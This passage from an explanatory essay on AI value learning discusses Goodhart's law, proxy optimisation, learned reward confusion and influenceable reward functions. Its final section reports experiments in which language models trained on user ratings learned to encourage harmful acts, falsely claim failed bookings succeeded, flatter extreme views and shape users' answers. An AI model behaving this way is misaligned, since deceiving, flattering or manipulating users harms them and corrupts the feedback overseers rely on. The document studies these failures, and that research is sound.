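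These difficulties are especially serious for answer-defined values. The rule "adopt Nora's answer" is uninfluenceable only if the AI is certain that she would give the same answer no matter when it asked or how it worded the question. Her answers do change, so the designers would have to decide in advance which question counts or, as the paper proposes, have the AI use the answer she would have given under a policy it didn't choose. They would also have to define "Nora" and "answer" precisely enough for a machine. They couldn't leave the details to be corrected later, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and his co-authors.

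## Shaped answers and Goodhart's law

Economists noticed a similar problem long before anyone studied riggable learning processes. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a school teaches only what is on the test, the scores no longer show how much the pupils know.

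*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands on an earlier list by Garrabrant and distinguishes four forms of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, someone with a goal *G* optimises a measure *M*, which breaks the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*. Here *M* is Nora's answer and *G* is what she cares about. We assume for now that *G* exists whether or not anyone asks her about it.

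### Four ways for the answers to fail

The regressional form comes from noise in the measure:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Suppose Nora rates 100 ways of spending a morning, and each rating is the morning's true value plus a random error. The values and errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will be about 3.5 on average, but half of that is error, so that morning's true value will be about 1.8. The best morning on the list is worth about 2.5. Manheim and Garrabrant consider some loss of this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. The loss is fairly harmless here, since a morning chosen at random is worth 0 on average. It also shrinks with more data. If Nora rates every morning four times and the AI picks the one with the highest average rating, that morning will be worth about 2.2 on average.

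In the extremal form, optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Suppose a run of *t* hours is worth 10*t* − 5*t*² to Nora, and the AI has asked her only about runs of a quarter of an hour and half an hour. Her answers are exact, and the AI draws a straight line through them. The line gives a four-hour run a value of about 26, but the run's true value is −40. Asking her about longer runs would correct this. Sometimes the relationship changes beyond a certain point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the instrument reads too low. Similarly, Nora's answers may become less reliable when the AI asks about a life unlike any she has known.

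*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid because they already know what to worry about.

So far, the AI has only used Nora's answers to choose between options. In the causal form, it acts on something that the relationship between *M* and *G* depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills and builds so many that they change the wind.

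An AI could do this to Nora's answers in several ways. If a good mood makes her enjoy her mornings more and rate them higher, the AI can keep her in a good mood. Her enjoyment and her ratings both rise, but the ratings then vary only for other reasons, so the AI learns less from them about which mornings she prefers. The AI can also act on a step between her values and her answer, for example by reminding her only of the best moments of a run before asking whether she liked it. Or it can set the answer directly by writing "sleep" in its own records. Manheim and Garrabrant call this last case metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades.

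The adversarial form involves another agent with a different goal. Suppose a gym owner learns that the AI does whatever Nora's answers favour, and sends her an advertisement every evening just before the AI asks. The AI may be doing its best for Nora, but her answers now partly reflect what is good for the gym. Sometimes the person who chose the measure creates the problem by rewarding someone else for raising the measure. This is called the cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the money.

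### Where shaping the answers belongs

Shaping the answers fits the causal form best. An AI that chooses a leading question or a convenient time to ask changes the answer without changing what the person cares about. From the designers' point of view it is also a cobra effect, because they rewarded the AI for the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after such a reward as

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + M$$

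The AI in the cake-and-death example had no goal before its designers gave it *M*, so *M* is its whole goal. Manheim and Garrabrant list the cobra effect under the adversarial form but note that the ordinary version works through metric manipulation. "Adversarial" describes the relationship between the designers and the AI, and "causal" describes how the failure happens.

The causal description is more useful here because "adversarial" might wrongly suggest that the AI must have a hostile aim. The problem can also occur when everyone understands how answers relate to values. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the causal form, unlike the regressional and extremal ones, can occur without any uncertainty. An AI that asks Nora about her run at six may know that her evening answer is a better guide to what she cares about.

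Shaping also differs from ordinary measurement error in that repeating the question doesn't remove its effect. When Nora rated the mornings, her errors were unrelated to the AI's objective, so they tended to cancel out over several ratings. The leading question about cake and death gets the answer "death" 80% of the time, whatever the person values. If the AI asks it a thousand times, it will get "death" about 800 times, which gives it a precise estimate of the question's effect but no information about the person.

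Honest answers from other people wouldn't solve the problem either, as long as this person's latest answer still determines the AI's objective. They could make it worse, because the AI could use them to predict more accurately which wording produces which answer. The designers need information about how the AI's own choices affect what people say, and a rule that takes those effects into account.

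They also can't rule out the problem by checking beforehand that answers and values are correlated. Suppose they ask a thousand people the plain question, and 980 answers match what the person cares about. This is good evidence about the plain question, but the AI may write a different one. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, argues more generally that a correlation doesn't show whether raising a measure will keep improving the thing it stands for as optimisation pressure increases. It recommends using causal models to study the feedback between the two.

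### A proxy that fails though nobody touches the answers

Honest, unshaped answers can also badly mislead an AI. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell from her choice alone whether vegetables are an end or a means for her.

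The paper shows how much damage this confusion can do in a world with only three states. Suppose Nora wants to run a race. Ordinary days are worth 0 to her, and on each one a training place has a 1% chance of becoming available. A day of training is unpleasant and worth −1. After it, the AI can either keep her in training or enter her for a race the next day. The race is worth 100 and returns her to ordinary days.

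Nora honestly says that a training day is better than an ordinary day, because it can lead to a race. Suppose the AI learns the correct reward for everything else but gives each training day 5 instead of −1. Training once and then racing takes 102 days on average, including the wait, so the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | True reward per day | Reward per day as the AI scores it |
|---|---|---|
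| Train for one day, then race | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Train every day and never race | −1 | 5 |

The AI keeps Nora in training for ever, which is the worst possible result in this world.

To state the general result, Marklund and colleagues write the learned reward function, up to a change of scale, as a mixture:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here *r* is the true reward of a state, *V* is the state's value counting the future rewards it leads to, and *β* is the degree of confusion between them. If *β* stays above some fixed level, however small, the AI will get stuck in the intermediate state when the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough.

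A second theorem shows that a common learning method can produce complete confusion, with *β* equal to 1. People compare two single steps from the same starting point and consider where each step leads, but the algorithm assumes that they count only the reward from the step itself. If the comparisons connect all the states, the algorithm learns *V* instead of *r*, even with unlimited data.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained AI agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might keep asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient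 would leave and earn it no more reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state world, and that real learned reward functions probably won't be such neat mixtures. But they expect the problem wherever people can reach the most rewarding states only rarely and can return to a useful but unrewarding state as often as they like.

Nobody influences Nora's answers in this example, and the AI could have collected them all before it started work. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, so a failure can persist with unlimited honest data even when nobody has shaped the answers. This problem needs a different remedy from shaping, though. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an algorithm based on the assumption that people consider both the rewards in a course of events and the value of the state it ends in. The algorithm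 is meant to learn the two separately from people's choices. This might work for Nora because her choices still depend on what she wants, unlike the answers to the leading question about cake and death.

Van Roy also recommends that an AI keep learning about the reward while it acts. The genie who granted King Midas's wish could have asked whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold. Similarly, an AI that kept asking Nora about her training would probably hear an objection within a few weeks. But if her answers defined its objective, each new question would also give the AI a chance to shape her reply.

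### The case for using a proxy anyway

Proxies can still be worth using. The philosopher Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* that they let us make decisions when what we care about is too complicated or would take too many resources to measure. Whether we should maximise a proxy depends on how much we would lose by doing so and how much we would lose by choosing the alternative.

Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the value of a situation depends on several features, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another. Maximising the proxy then pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the resources that support it could go to a feature the proxy counts.

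Neth's numerical example can describe Nora's fitness, *x*, and her friendships, *y*. Their total value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and her limited time requires that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best she can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If her answers mention only fitness, the AI will raise *x* to 4.25 and let *y* fall to 0. If she starts with 3 of each, this leaves her worse off, because her total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if she starts with 2 of each, her total rises from 4 to 4.25.

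Even in that case, Nora ends up about 2.4 below the best possible result. Neth calls this difference the ideal proxy loss and compares it with the time and effort needed to find and maximise the true values. If a complete account of what she cares about would take time and effort worth more than 2.4 to her, she should use the proxy.

Neth gives two conditions under which maximising a proxy fails. Under "Minimal Balance", each of the best attainable situations keeps at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't lead to any of them. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every attainable situation that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Nora's example meets the first condition from either starting point, but it meets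 the second only if she starts with 3 of each.

These results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and optimising a proxy may do a lot of good first. They also leave out strategic behaviour. But the theorem about omitted features doesn't require the features in the proxy to be valuable in themselves. The proxy could be the number of favourable answers Nora gives, and maximising it would then take resources away from everything else that matters to her.

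One remedy Neth considers is to maximise a proxy until things start getting worse and then stop. We would only need to know whether things were improving, not measure our values exactly. Neth warns that this can be hard to know, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes. If the designers rely on Nora's reports to decide when to stop, the AI may also have a reason to shape those reports.

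### When there is no target to miss

Goodhart's law is about how a measure, *M*, relates to a goal, *G*, but if Nora's answers define her values, the two are the same. An AI that asks her at six, hears "sleep" and lets her sleep has then satisfied her values perfectly. If her answers mean that training days are good in themselves, an AI that keeps her in training forever also succeeds. The law therefore seems not to apply to an AI that can't miss its target.

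Some alignment researchers respond by restating the law so that it doesn't assume a true target. They think of a person as a physical system that we can describe in several reasonable ways, each implying somewhat different values. Goodhart's law is then the tendency for a world that is extremely good under one interpretation of a person's values to be bad under others. We could base an interpretation of Nora's values on her evening requests, on what she does at six, or on her regrets at eight. If the AI adopts "sleep" because she said so at six, the result is good under one interpretation and bad under the other two.

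The restatement also affects what a cautious AI should do. Suppose an ordinary good day scores 8, and the AI is considering a strange plan that scores 2 under four interpretations of Nora's values and 500 under a fifth. If exactly one interpretation were true and all five were equally likely, the plan would have an expected score of 101.6 and the AI should go ahead. But if no interpretation is uniquely true, the AI has a reason to avoid the plan, because such a large disagreement suggests that the usual ways of describing Nora's values no longer work in this case.

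One critic objected that all this shows only that a person's values are hard to infer, not that no good description of them exists. The critic also argued that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on true values existing, because it works like an impossibility result, which is stronger when it grants more favourable assumptions. If optimising a proxy goes wrong even when there is a true target, we shouldn't expect it to go well when there isn't one.

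This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that abandoning true values will make proxies safe, but it doesn't fully remove the difficulty for values defined by answers. Without true values as a target, there is no obvious way to measure the loss, so we still need to explain what makes the result bad.

Another critic saw no problem with preferences that depend on circumstances, as long as people's preferences are consistent within each set of circumstances and about which circumstances to be in. Nora might prefer the run when asked at ten in the evening and her bed when asked at six, and also prefer that the AI ask her at ten. That would settle her case, but it would help with the 1948 survey about journalists only if the people in it also had a consistent view about which question should come first.

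A simpler answer is that we can judge the definition by our own standards. Designers presumably define people's values by their answers because they expect the answers to reflect what those people care about. If the AI asks a leading question and causes three deaths, it has done exactly what the definition required, and we can conclude that the definition is bad. Armstrong judged the official result of the football match in the same way. Goodhart's law then applies to the gap between the answers and what the designers expected them to reflect.

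This requires much less than bringing back the true reward function. Neth shows that Minimal Balance depends only on which situations are best. Actual Balance depends only on which situations are better than others, and the ranking can be incomplete. We can therefore judge that an AI has made Nora's life worse without knowing how much worse, or exactly how much fitness is worth the loss of a friend. Someone who rejects even these rough comparisons won't accept the argument, but would also have no grounds for preferring one definition of her values to another.

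Our standards and our interpretations of Nora still depend on people, whom the AI can influence. Suppose it gradually changes her until she asks for sleep at ten, chooses sleep at six and has no regrets at eight. All three interpretations now agree, so we can no longer detect a problem by comparing them. To object, we would have to give some weight to what she wanted before the AI changed her.

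## Changing the answer by changing the person

An AI can get Nora to answer "sleep" by asking her at six in the morning, or by changing her so that she gives that answer at any hour.

### Saying, believing and wanting

An AI could change three things about Nora to get that answer. It could change only what she says, by asking a leading question. It could change what she believes, by falsely telling her that running will ruin her knees. She would then say "sleep" sincerely, but would take it back if she learned the truth. Or it could change what she wants, by making slow mornings so pleasant over several months that running no longer appeals to her. Only this last change makes her answer both sincere and true of her as she now is.

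A rule that defines values by answers treats these cases the same, because the answer is "sleep" each time. Designers could add checks. If Nora changes her answer when someone asks in neutral words, the AI probably changed only what she said. If she changes it after hearing the facts about knees, the AI changed what she believed. But neither check would reveal a change in what she wants. For that, the designers would have to compare her with her earlier self, or with the person she would have become without the AI, and then decide whose wishes count.

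The boundaries are less clear in practice. The post *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives a hypothetical example in which a person and an AI make dinner together, and the AI's remarks about how healthy or popular a dish is change what the person wants to eat. The remark about health changes what the person wants by changing a belief. The remark about popularity might do the same, or it might just make the dish more attractive. Even asking someone to choose can affect what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain.

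There is some evidence that AI can have lasting effects of this kind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and that the shift persisted for 14 days. An effect of question wording probably wouldn't last that long. But moral ratings are also answers, and they don't show by themselves whether the chatbot changed people's values or their beliefs about the behaviour they were judging.

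### A reward function that can change

Most of the theory of learning processes assumes that the person stays the same while the AI learns about her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

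$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of world states, *A* is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. The transition function *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the AI's action can change both. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score the person would give to a step if she were in state θ.

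Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them. A method that assumes people choose well may infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model beliefs separately, but note that designers would still have to decide which beliefs should count.

In this model, the same step can have several scores, one for each cognitive state. If no policy is best according to all of them, "the best policy" is undefined until someone decides which state's scores to use. Treating the person's state as part of the world and writing one reward function doesn't avoid this decision, because that function still has to give a single score to a step that she would score differently in different states.

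### Why the AI keeps pushing

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. An AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to his original state. His scores depend on which Bob is judging:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

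Suppose the designers score each step by Bob's reward function at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it. The first time the AI shows him the content, it scores −100. After that he is a believer, so each further step scores 100. Over *H* steps, the totals are

$$\text{do nothing: } 10H \qquad \text{always push: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

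Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 to 0), but pushing is better over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). The AI therefore always pushes in any run longer than two steps.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for finite worlds without chance events, in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the person switches to the second than it ever could without the switch, it will cause the switch whenever the run is long enough.

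Someone might accept that the AI should convert Bob because, if the scores are right, his life as a believer contains more reward. This requires adding up rewards over time and putting the scores of two very different Bobs on one scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both. Someone else might say that if Bob dreads becoming a believer, he should give the first push a much lower score. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would stop the AI. But the believing Bob could then raise his own scores to make the push worthwhile again, and the original Bob could respond by lowering his score further.

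Real-time reward can lead to a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose that someone's present self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to a push, while the self that a push produces gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to a push. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50, but pushing nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The AI pushes because the new self gives higher scores to everything. Adding 5 points to every outcome under the cake function had a similar effect on the AI choosing between cake and death.

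An AI that asks Nora each day what she values, and scores that day by her answer, has the same incentive. Even if she always tells the truth, the AI will gain by turning her into someone whose wishes are easier to satisfy.

### Lock-in

One remedy is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. The AI then has no reason to convert Bob, because his original self would give every push toward conspiracy theories −100. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest, it will draw him back in against his present wishes, because his earlier self would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will probably ask to remain one.

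Lock-in could also affect ordinary personal assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that targets a user's current preferences doesn't allow for later changes in the user or society.

In Carroll and colleagues' version of a cooking game, a robot can either lock in a person's preferences or change them. The two make soups together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person enjoys some jobs more than others and comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Suppose she starts out liking only plates. If the robot counts only her initial preferences, it will block her from putting an onion in a pot, even when that would help the team, in case she starts to like onions. If it uses real-time reward, it will block her from the plates until she takes up onions, because each soup gives her three onions to enjoy and only one plate.

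Counting only the initial preferences can also lead an AI to change them. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he still falls short and is now anxious.

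### The poet

Most people would probably side with the original Charlie, since the new one got his standard from needless anxiety. The choice is harder in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. But once he is a poet, he will dislike the life, and each further step of it will score −10.

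Nobody has deceived either version of Derek. The ambitious one has already accepted that poetry may make him unhappy, so his later unhappiness doesn't prove him wrong. The poet knows from experience what the life is like, and he is the one who has to live it. If the AI follows the ambitious Derek, it keeps the poet in a life he hates for the sake of a goal he no longer has. If it follows the poet, it lets a Derek who doesn't exist yet overrule the present Derek's greatest ambition.

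Carroll and colleagues lean towards leaving Derek alone, but say that readers may reasonably disagree. An AI that defined his values by his answers would settle the matter by choosing when to ask, because he would say "poet" before he started writing and "anything else" afterwards.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose scores count. For each one, the table shows its main fault and what the AI would do under it if Bob is not yet a believer and Derek is not yet a poet.

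| Notion | How it scores a step | Bob | Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | By the person's reward function at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
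| Initial reward | By the person's reward function at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Locks people in and can make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the reward functions the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Can't aim to improve on that course, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how the person's reward function develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Rules out helpful changes too, and often permits only inaction |
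| Myopic reward | By the person's present reward function, counting one step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Makes the AI less capable, and one step can be enough to influence someone |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose, and pursuing that function can still lead the person away from it |
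| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, the AI scores 10 for leaving Bob alone and 100 for converting him, because the man who results does the scoring. The AI makes Derek a poet, then lets him stop at the last step, so that the man who judges the whole period once again wants to have been a poet. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. An AI that judges everything it has done by Nora's latest answer is even closer to final reward.

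ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π qualifies only if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, π<sub>0</sub>:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one for which no other policy does better by one reward function without doing worse by another. If Nora would like coffee at seven whether she is keen to run or wants to sleep, the AI is allowed to make it, but it isn't allowed to wake her for the run, because if she wants to sleep she would rather it did nothing. Each extra state she could be in could rule out more actions. Kanwal and Tran expect that in real situations the AI would often do nothing under this rule.

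Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either risk building an AI that rarely does anything, or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk sometimes getting it wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

### Guarantees for preferences that the AI cannot affect

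Much of the difficulty disappears if people's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game with many rounds. In each round, the person acts, and the assistant responds after seeing her action but not her current preference. Their shared reward depends on that preference and both actions. Her preferences may differ in every round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them.

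Under this condition, the researchers give efficient methods for the two to learn to cooperate. Over *T* rounds, the two earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. If the two agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows only as about √*T*. Either way, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a better percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

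The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, the person has only nine signals, and the assistant scores 1 for guessing the preference correctly. For each signal, the assistant can guess at most one preference more than half the time, so at least one of the ten is left over. An opponent who has watched the earlier rounds can pick a leftover preference in every round, and the person and assistant will then be right at most half the time. In hindsight, the best fixed policies would have been right at least 90% of the time, by giving each of the nine most common preferences its own signal. The person and assistant therefore fall short of those policies by at least 0.4 per round on average, however long they play. They also miss the 63% standard, since 63% of 90% is about 57%.

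This worst case, in which an opponent chooses preferences to defeat the assistant, is a poor model of a person whom an AI has persuaded. Persuasion may well make her preferences easier to predict, and it would also improve the assistant's score, because the researchers' measure judges performance by whatever preferences she ends up with. An assistant that persuaded her to want the same simple thing every day could score perfectly. The guarantee is therefore useful when an AI has to keep up with changes it didn't cause, but it can't show whether a change the AI did cause was acceptable.

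### Influence that people welcome

Preventing all influence would also prevent much of what people want from AI. A good tutor changes what pupils believe and often what they enjoy, and people may go to therapy because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

In one example of the problem, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once she is energetic, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired.

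These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. A rule that gets Diana off the couch also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, although some would call the nudge paternalistic.

We can see a difference between the cases, so one could object that the model must be leaving something out. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could in practice collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. The cases seem to differ in how the change happens and what it does to the person, and a record of Bob's and Diana's answers would contain neither.

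*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, tries to describe the difference in words. Its criteria for distorted value judgements exclude cases where the AI helps a user articulate values she already held, where her values change because the AI corrected a factual mistake, and where she considers the AI's view but reaches her own conclusion. By these criteria, an AI that told Nora the truth about running and knees would not be distorting her values, even if she then gave up running.

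The criteria help less when nobody has made a mistake and the value is new. Someone who learns to love music that once bored her has gained a value, not just discovered one she already had. She may be glad of the change, but so is the believing Bob, so her approval afterwards doesn't show whether the influence was acceptable. Asking permission beforehand would often help, although the tired Diana would refuse and the ambitious Derek would agree.

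### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting how much an AI may change people. They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should control it instead of trying to eliminate it. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they model a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. They also separate the AI's actions from how it presents information and asks questions, so designers can trace an effect to one or the other.

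For beliefs, they propose that an AI should not increase the expected factual error in anything that a person's preferences depend on. This would rule out the lie about Nora's knees. For preferences, they compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>. If θ<sub>t</sub> now stands for the person's preferences at time *t* and *d* measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the gap at that time is

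$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The gaps must add up to no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ.

Suppose Nora's liking for morning runs would stay at 8 out of 10 without the AI, but under the AI's plan it would be 7.5 after one week, then 7, 6.5 and 6. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. A budget of 4 for the total would rule out the plan, and so would a limit of 1.5 on any one gap.

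For an educational AI, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor's influence as the baseline instead of inaction. The AI could then change a pupil's interests about as much as a tutor would. ParetoUD would allow such a change only if the AI's policy scored at least as well as inaction under every reward function the pupil could come to have. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. They want designers to be open about how they judge which courses are harmful.

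The proposal is a sketch, and its formula has gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they may be from the baseline, so a sudden change of 1.5 in the first week would be allowed. The formula also compares only averages. A plan with an even chance of raising Nora's liking for runs to 10 or lowering it to 6 has an average of 8, so it counts as no influence. The constrained notion of Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence, because it compares the probabilities of every possible course and not only their average.

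Measurement is a more serious problem. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the AI or its designers must estimate them from what people do and say. If the estimate comes mainly from Nora's answers, an AI could stay within its budget by getting her to keep answering "8" while her liking for runs fell to 6.

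## Experiments with language models trained on people's approval

No deployed AI system takes a person's answers to its own questions as the definition of her values, so nobody has observed this exact failure. The closest case is a language model trained on people's ratings. In RLHF, developers collect people's judgements of a model's responses, usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to score well on the predictions. This makes people's judgements the target, as the first premise of the argument for shaping requires. Experiments on such models can test whether training produces models that influence the people who rate them, which an incentive alone doesn't establish.

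A model's ratings can rise for several bad reasons. Suppose developers use Nora's ratings to train the AI that controls her alarm, and the alarm breaks. The AI could tell her that it has set the alarm and get a good rating before she oversleeps. This misleads her about its work but doesn't change her wish to run. It could also praise whatever she already feels like doing. Or it could talk her out of the run, so she no longer asks for an alarm. Only the last of these shapes what she says she wants, and the experiments contain less evidence of it than of the other two.

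### Training on simulated users

The first detailed demonstration came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Another language model had written about 130,000 opening situations for these conversations.
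2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

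They chose this method because companies mostly receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, whereas standard RLHF needs people to compare two replies to the same prompt. They ran the procedure in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or violence | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
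| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event; the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because the simulated experience is pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
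| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

One simulated user in the therapy setting was a pharmacist who was considering taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because the model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

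In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. It also misled users about its work when it falsely claimed to have made a booking. Two other behaviours come closer to shaping the answers. After a failed booking, the model might reply, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If this changes the user's mind, she no longer wants something the model can't provide. In the advice setting, the model influenced what users did at one point in the conversation and received higher ratings later in it. Bob's AI similarly accepted a bad score for the first push in return for better scores from the man it had converted.

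Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values. They think the model exploited flaws in how users rate replies rather than changing how users rate them, although they concede that the mathematics allows either description. Their conversations had only one or two turns. They tried training over as many as ten, which would give slower forms of influence time to work, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to influence an answer within a short conversation, but they don't test whether it would learn a plan like the one in which Nora loses interest in running over several months.

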